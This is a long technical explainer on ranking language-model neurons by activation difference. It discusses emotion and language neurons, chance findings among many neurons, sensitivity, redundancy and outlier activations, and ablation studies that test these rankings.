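For each emotion, they silenced the top 0.5% of neurons and measured the change in accuracy on new clips. In the table, the first number in each pair is the change for the emotion used to select the neurons, and the second is the average change for the other emotions. Both are in percentage points, averaged over three datasets. Random neurons have only one number because they aren't selected for any emotion.

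| Selector | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Firing frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Distance from average frequency | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Gap between top two emotions | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Firing frequency alone did badly because it does not compare one emotion with another. In Audio Flamingo 3 it selected neurons the model needed for every emotion. The last two selectors, which do compare frequencies, lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points for the chosen emotion and had little effect on the others. Amplifying the same neurons raised accuracy for the chosen emotion by about 2 to 3 points.

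This is good evidence that the selected neurons affect which emotion the model chooses, but it is less clear that they help the model recognise the emotion. Silencing the "anger" neurons could just make the model less likely to answer "anger" on any clip, which would lower accuracy on angry clips and might slightly raise it on others. The small positive changes in the last row would fit that explanation.

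The selectivity also depends on how many neurons the researchers silence. As they silenced a larger fraction, accuracy fell further for the chosen emotion but also began to fall for the others.

### Language-specific neurons

Researchers have used these rankings most to look for language-specific neurons. Kojima and colleagues collected 500 texts in each of six languages, ranked units by average precision, and selected the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000. They then held each selected unit at its median activation for the target language while the model wrote without a prompt. Averaged over the six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in a small XGLM model and from 12% to 93% in a BLOOM model, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama 2 7B. The researchers ranked about 1.36 million units in Llama 2 7B, nearly four times its number of MLP neurons, so their lists may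 include units that are not neurons in the sense used here.

Tang and colleagues silenced the 1% of neurons that their entropy method selected, and Llama 2 7B got worse at predicting text mainly in the language those neurons were selected for. When they used average activation instead of firing frequency in the same formula, silencing the selected neurons did more damage to other languages. Entropy worked well for languages, but it did poorly for emotions in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

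*Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests the method in a more practical setting, where the prompt already tells an instruction-tuned model which language to use. It follows Kojima and colleagues' procedure with four models, six languages and two tasks (answering questions and summarising news). The share of responses in the wrong language fell in 29 of the 48 combinations, rose in 13 and stayed the same in 6.

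The researchers report an average reduction of 0.83%. A simple average of their 48 results is about 2.5 percentage points, which is still small, and about 70% of that comes from one model, BLOOMZ, responding in Japanese. Some of the other models had little room to improve. Llama 3 8B, for example, initially used the wrong language in at most 14% of its responses.

Xie and colleagues identify two reasons for the failures. First, the intervention usually made words in the target language more probable, but often not enough to make one of them the most probable word. The models always wrote the most probable word, so in those cases their output stayed in the wrong language.

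Second, the intervention changed what the models said as well as the language they used. When Llama 3 8B answered questions in Japanese, the intervention corrected the language of 10% of responses and switched another 6% to a wrong language. The content became more similar to the reference answer in 19% of cases and less similar in 18%. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) likewise found that amplification could steer models towards nearly all the languages tested, but generally made them worse at tasks in other languages.

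The selected neurons may respond to something that accompanies a language, such as its script, rather than to the language itself. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied the entropy method to the same sentences written in their usual script and in Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the two versions of Hindi gave almost entirely different lists, and the lists for Latin-script Hindi shared almost no neurons with those for English. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the lists much less than changing the script did. Many "Hindi neurons" therefore seem to respond to the Devanagari script or to particular words in it, which is the same problem as the topic imbalance described earlier.

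A set of neurons can influence which language a model writes in without any one of them controlling it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many language-specific neurons spread throughout a model, but none that determined the output language by itself.

### Chance differences among many neurons

A model has so many neurons that some will differ a lot between two small sets of prompts by chance. Suppose that none of a model's 300,000 neurons responds to the property of interest, and that their activations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. With 8 prompts in each set, the variance of $\delta_j$ is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so its standard deviation is 0.5. A difference larger than 2 in either direction is more than four standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of about 0.00006 for any one neuron. Among 300,000 neurons, we would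 expect about 19 such differences, and the largest would typically be about 2.4.

If we keep the top 0.1%, we get a list of 300 neurons with differences of at least about 1.6, all of them due to chance. A neuron that does respond to the property makes the list only if its measured difference also exceeds this cut-off. The table shows how this depends on the number of prompts. The last two columns give the probability that a neuron with a true difference of 0.5 or 1 exceeds the cut-off.

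| Prompts a side | Largest chance difference | Cut-off for the top 0.1% | True difference 0.5 | True difference 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1% | 10% |
| 30 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 9% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 60% | over 99% |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.21 | over 99% | over 99% |

Real activations aren't independent or normally distributed, so these numbers are only a guide. Some real differences are also far larger than 1 standard deviation, and eight prompts on each side can be enough to detect them. But you can't tell from the list alone which neurons are on it by chance.

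The other scores don't solve this problem. Cohen's d can make it worse, because we estimate each neuron's standard deviation from the same few prompts, and some neurons will look steadier than they are. With 8 prompts a side and 300,000 neurons, we would expect the largest $d$ arising by chance to be about 3.8. Average precision ignores the size of the activations, but there are only 12,870 ways to divide 16 texts into two groups of eight. An irrelevant neuron therefore has a 1 in 12,870 chance of activating more on every positive text than on any negative one, and we would expect about 23 of 300,000 neurons to get a perfect score by chance.

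In a well-known neuroscience example of the same mistake, researchers in 2009 showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis, which tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove these findings.

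The simplest such correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 300,000 neurons, a difference would have to exceed about 2.6 standard deviations to count as significant if there are 8 prompts on each side, or 0.74 if there are 100.

Another check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole selection, so that any neurons it finds are selected by chance. Zhou did this 20 times, and silencing the resulting neurons never reduced the recognition of fear as much as silencing the original ones. This supports the list as a whole, but its membership was unstable. Across five folds of the data, the lists for fear had an average pairwise overlap of 0.20 (the share of neurons on either list that were on both).

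Zhao and colleagues found that a small number of clips per emotion gave nearly the same intervention effects as hundreds. This is consistent with the calculation above, because each clip supplies many tokens, and a few strongly responding neurons could produce most of the effect even if the rest of the ranked list changes.

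## Why a large activation difference need not mean a large effect

With enough prompts, sampling error shrinks, and the neurons at the top of the list really do differ in mean activation between the two sets. They may still have little effect on the behaviour, because a neuron's effect depends on both how much its activation changes and how strongly the rest of the model responds to that change.

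### Difference times sensitivity

Suppose we take the neurons of one MLP block and move their activations $a$ from the negative average to the positive average, while everything else that feeds into later layers stays the same. For small changes, the behaviour score $M$ responds almost linearly:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}.$$

The sensitivity $g_j$ is how much $M$ changes per unit increase in neuron $j$'s activation. It depends on the neuron's output weights and on what later layers do with its output, and researchers can estimate it from gradients. Neuron $j$ contributes $g_j\delta_j$ to the change in $M$, but ranking neurons by $|\delta_j|$ leaves out $g_j$.

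The sum covers only the part of the difference in $M$ that passes through this block. Extending it to every neuron in the model would count some effects twice. For example, if a neuron in layer 5 activates one in layer 10, the first neuron's sensitivity already includes its effect through the second.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves a more general version. If we split the change in a model's internal state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole change. Splitting the change into single neurons' contributions is one example.

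Parts of an activation difference can have opposing effects, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped the final residual-stream state between positive and negative film reviews and measured the model's preference for "terrible" over "great". Swapping the state along one well-chosen direction shifted this preference 3.24 times as far as swapping the whole state. The other directions together must therefore shift it the opposite way by roughly 2.24 times the effect of the full swap.

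### An example with five neurons

Suppose a block has five neurons, and $M$ is a linear function of their activations.

| Neuron | Difference $\delta_j$ | Sensitivity $g_j$ | Contribution $g_j\delta_j$ | Share of δ's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 78.7% |
| B | 2 | −0.3 | −0.60 | 19.7% |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| D | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.4% |
| E | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
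| All | | | 1.05 | 100% |

Adding the full vector raises $M$ by 1.05. Selecting the two neurons with the largest differences gives A and B, which account for 98% of the vector's squared length. But adding only their entries lowers $M$ by 0.40, which pushes the model away from the behaviour. Adding only the entries for C and D raises $M$ by 1.45, although they account for less than 2% of the squared length.

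Neuron E has no activation difference, so it ranks last. But if its activation is 1 in both sets, silencing it lowers $M$ by 3 in each, more than any other change in this example. E can therefore have a large effect on $M$ even though it doesn't explain why $M$ differs between the sets.

Researchers who rank neurons by $\delta_j$ and then silence them are therefore measuring two different things. On a typical positive example, setting a neuron to its negative average lowers $M$ by about $g_j\delta_j$, while setting it to zero lowers $M$ by about $g_j a_j$. If a neuron averages 10 on the positive set and 9 on the negative set, $\delta_j$ is only 1, but silencing the neuron changes its activation by about 10. This may also take the activation far outside its normal range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares ablations by the size of the change they make, or "dose", and finds that replacing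 a component with zero can give a very different dose from replacing it with its average.

### Why the theoretical guarantee does not cover single neurons

Belrose's post for EleutherAI proves that $\beta\cdot\delta > 0$ for every admissible predictor. Here $g$ plays the role of $\beta$, and the five neurons satisfy the condition because $g\cdot\delta = 1.05$. But the condition applies only to the sum over neurons, so any one term can be negative if the others outweigh it, including the term for the neuron with the largest difference.

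Keeping only the largest entries of δ gives a different vector, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. In the example, the vector that keeps only A and B has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with δ but still moves $M$ the wrong way.

We can calculate when this is possible. Suppose the shortened vector keeps a fraction $f$ of the squared length of δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the discarded entries contribute at most $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{1-f}$ to $M$. The shortened vector is therefore certain to raise $M$ if

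$$\cos(g,\delta) > \sqrt{1-f}.$$

For the five neurons, this requires a cosine above 0.13, but the cosine between $g$ and δ is only 0.06. Small cosines are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions. In the earlier case of normally distributed entries, where the top 0.1% account for only 1.3% of the squared length, the cosine would have to exceed 0.993. A short list may still raise $M$ in practice, but Belrose's theorems don't guarantee it.

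### Neurons that detect a property without producing the behaviour

The simplest cause of a misleading ranking is a neuron that responds to the property but has little effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives a small example. A network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output equals $x$. The first and third values change by the same amount between any two inputs, so they rank equally, even though the first has no effect on the output. The second value never changes, so it ranks last, even though the output is most sensitive to it.

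Few neurons in a real transformer have output weights of exactly zero, but several neurons' outputs can cancel. For instance, if two neurons have opposite output weights and both activations rise by 3, both neurons will rank highly, but their joint effect is zero. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP block and only 768 coordinates in its residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on the block's output.

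A sparse-autoencoder feature can also respond to a concept without having much effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* scores features in Gemma 2 in two ways. The input score is high if a feature fires on the words it represents, and the output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write those words. Few features scored highly on both. In the first half of the layers, features typically had high input scores but output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed.

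One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The output score only measures the effect on the feature's own words, so a feature with a low score can still change what the model writes. But this is the wrong feature to amplify if we want the model to write "primary".

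Other neurons respond to a property but lower performance on the task, as neuron B does. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) selected neurons that respond to the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action), removed them, and finetuned the models to identify semantic roles. Performance fell by 2.9% in the smallest of four models but rose by 14.4% in the largest. The study selected neurons by principal component analysis, not by a difference in means, and finetuning after the removal may have changed the result. Still, it shows that we can't infer whether a neuron helps or hurts performance from what it responds to.

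### Differences between reading and writing

A neuron's activation can also depend on whether the model has just read an example of the behaviour or is about to produce one. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word, and the correct answer for "big" is "small". One neuron has an activation of 3 at the word "small". Another has an activation of 1 at the token before it, where the model predicts the answer. If we measure activations at "small", the first neuron ranks higher. But its activation is zero when the model predicts the answer, so silencing it has no effect on that answer.

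Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much this matters for steering vectors. They computed vectors from different parts of the text and used them to make three models mention a given topic, adopt a style, refuse requests or write nonsense. In every case they kept the best result over a range of layers and strengths. The table gives the share of responses that were readable and showed the target behaviour, averaged over models and several ways of computing the vector.

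| Text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Vectors from the answer alone worked worst, even though only the answer shows the behaviour directly. Vectors from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, worked best.

Averaging activations over a prompt and its answer also worked fairly well. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a model partway through an emoji-heavy answer is also preparing to write more emojis. To test this, they took a direction from the activations just before the model starts writing and removed it from the prompt-and-answer vectors. The success rate fell in all three models, for example from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen2.5-7B. They also used 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving opposites, where the model has little left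 to prepare once it has answered. On these tasks, vectors from the finished answers did much worse than vectors from just before the answers.

These experiments used whole vectors, but a ranking of neurons depends on the same measurements. Herring and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the prompt, which largely avoids the problem. It is more likely to affect researchers who average activations over finished answers.

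### Unequal scales and outlier coordinates

The size of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. In a gated neuron, we can multiply the input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ by 10 and divide the output weights by 10. The model still computes the same function, but $\delta_j$ is ten times as large and $g_j$ is a tenth as large, so their product $g_j\delta_j$ stays the same. By choosing different factors for different neurons, we could put almost any neuron with a nonzero difference at the top of a list ranked by the size of the difference, without changing the model's behaviour.

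Dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation $s_j$ fixes this problem, because the result, Cohen's $d$, doesn't depend on the activation's scale. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) uses Cohen's $d$ to rank neurons that distinguish original prose from AI-written prose. But a neuron's contribution to $M$ is $(g_j s_j)\,d_j$, so this ranking leaves out the factor $g_j s_j$.

A small difference in average activation can also have a large effect. The Swish function in many gated neurons never goes below about −0.28, so if two languages both produce negative values, their averages can't differ by more than 0.28. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of these values between languages, including the negative ones. Two earlier methods choose neurons by how often they fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing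 the values of the neurons they chose for English with averages from other languages caused no measurable damage. The same replacement on the neurons chosen by the new method raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47.

The largest differences in scale are in the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every model it examined has a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times as large as the median. The largest values vary widely between models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

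Such coordinates can rank highest even if they have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a coordinate averages 8,008 on the positive set and 8,000 on the negative set. The difference of 8 may be the largest in the vector, but it is only 0.1% of the coordinate's value. Normalisation divides the vector by its size, which this coordinate largely determines, so the main effect of adding 8 is to shrink the other coordinates by about 0.1%. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, likewise point out that a coordinate can grow very large with little effect on what the next block computes.

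Setting the large coordinate to zero, however, would make the other 1,500 coordinates about 200 times larger after normalisation, because if their typical size is 1, their combined length is only about 39. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting the largest activations to zero severely damaged the models, while fixing them at their average values did little harm. These activations, which are a real counterpart of neuron E, are nearly constant across inputs, and the model seems to use them as fixed offsets.

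They also occur mostly at the first token or at punctuation, so an average over all tokens can depend on the length of the text. If the first token has a value of 8,000 and the others are near zero, the average is about 400 for a text of 20 tokens and 320 for one of 25. This small difference in length between the sets would produce a difference of about 80 in this coordinate.

Which coordinates become so large depends on chance events in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds, and no coordinate was among the three largest in more than one version. The extreme values also occur outside the residual stream. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them back to the hidden layer of an MLP block, where the neurons are. Standardising each coordinate reduces their influence on a ranking. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for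 Text Embeddings* (2026) describes the same step as a known remedy when outliers dominate cosine similarity.

### Redundancy

Sometimes either of two neurons is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose each has an activation of 1 on the positive set and 0 on the negative set, and

$$M = a_1 + a_2 - a_1a_2.$$

Then $M$ is 1 if at least one neuron is active and 0 if neither is. Both neurons have a large activation difference, so the ranking selects both. On a positive example, silencing either one alone has no effect, but silencing both lowers $M$ from 1 to 0. The ranking therefore correctly includes both neurons, and testing them one at a time is misleading.

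The ranking can also miss neurons that act as backups. A neuron that becomes active only when another is silenced has no activation difference while the model runs normally. If we silence the neurons on our list, the backups may take over, so the behaviour hardly changes.

Researchers have studied this mainly in attention heads. In one well-known task, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence about Mary and John that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to" and has to continue with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the main ones lowers the logit gap between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Backup heads make up for most of the loss, as their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. If we overlooked the backups, we would wrongly conclude that the main heads hardly matter.

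### Saturation and interaction

The first-order formula assumes that $M$'s sensitivity to a neuron stays constant as activations change. But a neuron's effect can saturate, so that further increases in its activation don't change $M$. Suppose $M$ rises by 2 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. If the neuron averages 3 on the negative set and 6 on the positive set, its difference of 3 contributes nothing to the difference in $M$. Setting its activation to 0 would lower $M$ by 2 on both sets.

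Sensitivity can also depend on other neurons. A second-order formula by Tanyel and Ayvaz shows how this affects tests of single neurons. If we raise only neuron $j$ from its negative to its positive value, the change in $M$ is approximately

$$g_j\delta_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k\neq j} H_{jk}\,\delta_j\delta_k,$$

where $H_{jk}$ is the amount by which neuron $j$'s sensitivity rises when neuron $k$'s activation rises by 1. Both $g_j$ and $H_{jk}$ are measured halfway between the two states. If we instead start from the positive state and lower only neuron $j$, the fall in $M$ follows the same formula with a plus sign before the sum.

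For the two redundant neurons, $g_j = 0.5$ and $H_{12} = -1$. Raising one of them from the negative state increases $M$ by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while silencing one in the positive state lowers it by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the behaviour needs both neurons, so that $M = a_1a_2$, then $H_{12} = 1$, so raising one has no effect and silencing one removes the behaviour. The activation differences are the same in all of these cases, so we can't use them to predict which kind of test will detect an effect.

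Averaging can also hide an effect. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 in half of the matched pairs, where its sensitivity is 1, and falls by 1 in the other half, where its sensitivity is −1. The neuron raises $M$ by 1 in every pair, but its average activation difference is zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid this problem by multiplying the difference by the sensitivity within each pair before averaging.

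### Concepts spread over many neurons

Many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose 10 neurons have a difference of 1, another 1,000 have a difference of 0.1, and all have a sensitivity of 0.1. The first 10 neurons raise $M$ by 1 in total, and the other 1,000 raise it by 10. The top 10 neurons do have the largest individual effects, but they account for only 9% of the total.

A signal can be more concentrated in some models than in others. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads that help five models copy a website's name or IP address from the prompt. It ranked the output coordinates of selected heads by the effect of silencing each one, and separately by how much each one's activation revealed about whether the model was doing this task. The two rankings had the same top coordinate in only one model,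 Qwen3.5-4B, where that coordinate alone detected the task perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

In Qwen3-8B, one whole head also reached 1.000, but its best coordinate by ablation reached only 0.665, about the same as random coordinates from that head (0.633 on average). The signal in that head seems to depend on many coordinates together. In Qwen3.5-4B, the best coordinate did well on the original data but fell to 0.535, close to chance, on records from a different source, while the detector that used all the selected heads stayed at 1.000.

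Kadir and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are not MLP neurons. In standard attention, a head's output, like the residual stream, can be rotated without changing the model's behavior, so there is little reason to expect a signal to line up with one coordinate.

### When the ranking should work

A ranking by activation difference is most reliable when the neurons have similar sensitivities. If all the sensitivities were equal, ranking by $|\delta_j|$ would give the same order as ranking by effect. If they differ by at most a factor of 3, a neuron with a difference of 4 still has a larger effect than one with a difference of 1.

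More generally, suppose that sensitivity is unrelated to activation difference. The correlation between the logarithm of $|\delta_j|$ and the logarithm of the effect's size then depends on how much the differences and sensitivities vary on a logarithmic scale. It is 0.89 if the differences have twice the standard deviation of the sensitivities, 0.71 if the standard deviations are equal, and 0.45 if the differences have half the standard deviation. These correlations don't account for the effect's sign, so a good ranking by size may still mix neurons that promote the behaviour with neurons that suppress it.

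Besides balancing the two sets, researchers should measure the activations where the model is about to produce the behaviour. It also helps if the pairs differ in similar ways. Braun found that for the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the differences within individual pairs were on average more than four times as long as the mean difference. Most of what distinguished the two texts in each pair therefore cancelled out in the average, which described few pairs well.

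A few unusual examples can also dominate the average. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a concept in Gemma 3 27B for which a few pairs had activation differences about ten times as long as the rest. Scaling all the differences to the same length before averaging improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts in that model, but the benefit did not carry over to two other models.

Finally, the behaviour should depend on a small number of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* found that some behaviours do, but it selected the neurons by estimating their effects from gradients, so its results don't show that activation differences would find the same ones.

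*Soft Reasoning* (2025) gives a more direct example of a successful ranking. The researchers took the 25% of neurons that fired most often, then kept the 20% of those with the largest positive activation differences, which left 5% of all neurons. Masking these lowered the model's accuracy from 62.14% to 13.27%, while masking the same number of random neurons lowered it to 41.89%. Some of that gap may come from selecting neurons that fire often, because silencing them is likely to do more damage whatever their activation differences. A fairer comparison would have drawn the random neurons from the same 25%.

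## What happened when neuron rankings were tested by intervention

Ranking units by activation difference can fail in theory. To find out how often it fails in real networks, researchers rank a network's units, change the ones at the top or bottom, and measure how the output changes. The results are mixed, partly because the tests have weaknesses.

### Class-selective units in image networks

Much of the early work used image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than other units. They scored each unit by

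$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. The top of the fraction is an activation difference, and the bottom removes the unit's scale. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, and zeroing a highly selective unit often barely raised the loss. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In a 50-layer network trained on the larger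 ImageNet dataset, selective units were no more important than others.

But this test measured damage across all classes together, while selectivity is about a single class. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit lowers accuracy on only one of them, by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by just 0.05 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that removing a single unit tended to significantly reduce accuracy on a few classes. A unit's selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of its importance for a specific class. A ranking can therefore help identify which units matter for the behaviour it was based on, even if it is useless as a measure of their general importance.

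Other ablation studies also disagreed with each other. In one, removing units in groups suggested that selectivity was beneficial, but removing them one at a time did not. Ukita found that removing units highly selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suggest that relying on single-unit ablation could explain the conflict, because a network can often lose one of several redundant units without harm.

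Leavitt and Morcos instead penalized selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand a network. That seems too strong, because a network that could have learned to do without selective units may still depend on them once it has learned to use them.

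### Good classifiers and good rankings

Researchers often ranked a language model's neurons with a probe, then judged the ranking by how accurate the same probe was with only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identify two problems with this evaluation. The accuracy depends on the probe as well as the ranking, and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

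"On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models" compared three ways to rank the 768 coordinates of a layer's output in M-BERT, a multilingual model. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they are not MLP neurons. The first method ranks coordinates by the size of a linear probe's weights. The second adds coordinates one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes normal distributions. The third, called Probeless, ranks coordinates by the absolute difference in means between labels, summed over all pairs if there are more than two labels. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute (such as tense or gender), and layer.

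To separate the effect of the probe from the effect of the ranking, the researchers tested each probe with every ranking, including random and reversed ones. Even with a reversed ranking, which puts the least informative coordinates first, the normal-distribution probe was sometimes more accurate than the linear probe with its own ranking, partly because the normal-distribution probe tended to memorise which words had which label. With only a few coordinates, the linear probe did better with the normal-distribution probe's ranking than with its own. Of the three ranking methods, the difference in means usually did worst in these tests.

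It did much better when Antverg and Belinkov intervened. They moved the top coordinates towards the average for a different label,

$$h_j' = h_j + \alpha_j\,\delta_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest. They then checked which word the model predicted. The intervention succeeded if the word stayed the same but its form changed, as when "makes" becomes "made". For each ranking, they recorded the success rate at the point where changing more coordinates stopped helping. Averaged over English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender at three layers each, the results were:

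| Ranking | Successful changes | Coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 36% | 44 |
| Linear probe's weights | 32% | 79 |
| Normal-distribution probe | 25% | 96 |

This is some of the best evidence for ranking by activation difference, although the linear probe's ranking did about as well in a second multilingual model, XLM-R. However, the test favours the difference in means because it shifts each coordinate in proportion to $\delta_j$, so ranking by $|\delta_j|$ selects the coordinates that will move furthest. The result supports using the ranking to decide which entries of a steering vector to keep, but it doesn't show that the model is especially sensitive to those coordinates. Using this ranking also caused more unintended changes than using the other two.

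More recently, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reported a consistent result for steering vectors. Keeping only the largest entries of a residual-stream difference in means, about half of them, preserved over 90% of its effect.

Antverg and Belinkov learned almost nothing from setting coordinates to zero. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 coordinates changed 37% of words as intended, while setting the same 50 to zero changed none as intended and caused errors on only 1% of words. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates at that layer without affecting the output. The task may have been too easy for zeroing to disrupt, because the model's input included the word it had to predict.

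### Stable rankings that chose badly

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that a ranking is reliable if it barely changes when computed from different data. They ranked the rows of weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of five language models with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Each row computes one number in a layer's output, so removing a row sets that number to zero.

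The study compared seven selectors. Four were simple baselines: random choice, the average size of a row's weights, the average size of its output (its activation), and Wanda, which combines the weights with the size of the inputs. Two were attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients, which estimate how much each row affects the model's output. The seventh combined the rankings from these two attribution methods.

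A good selector should identify rows the model can do without. The researchers therefore removed the 30% of rows each selector ranked lowest and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is the rank correlation between the rankings computed from 8 and from 128 text samples.

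| Selector | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without the highest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at identifying dispensable rows. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 139,874 is worse than giving every token the same probability. The researchers found the same mismatch between stability and accuracy in Qwen3-8B. A ranking can be stable but inaccurate when its selector measures the wrong quantity precisely, and more data will not correct this.

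The attribution methods also preserved more of the larger models' ability to answer questions. After the lowest-ranked 30% of neurons in the combined ranking were removed, Gemma 3 12B averaged 50% accuracy on eight standard tests and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 39%. With the baseline selectors, accuracy fell to around 28%, about the level of guessing.

The last column of the table is less informative because every model in it has stopped working, so a perplexity of 8 million is not meaningfully worse than one of 1 million.

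On this model, LRP's advantage over the baselines seems to come from choosing the right layers rather than the right rows within them. When Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from each layer as LRP did, but chose the rows at random, perplexity was 459, better than LRP's 830. Integrated gradients did identify the right rows, since its perplexity was 98, compared with 1,301 for its matching random control.

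The study's activation selector measures how large a row's output is on ordinary text and does not compare two sets, so the study does not directly test ranking by activation difference. The selector also ranks rows from different kinds of layer together without dividing by the standard deviation, a step that might have helped. The result still gives reason for caution about choosing a selector on the grounds that its lists are reproducible.

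### Which sparse-autoencoder features worked

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, tested the difference in means itself, but ranked sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. They fine-tuned three models on sets of factual questions. Some sets contained only facts the model already knew, some contained only facts it did not know, and five mixed the two. Training on unknown facts made the models worse at recalling what they had known. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.3% of separate test questions correctly after training on known facts and 17.8% after training on unknown ones.

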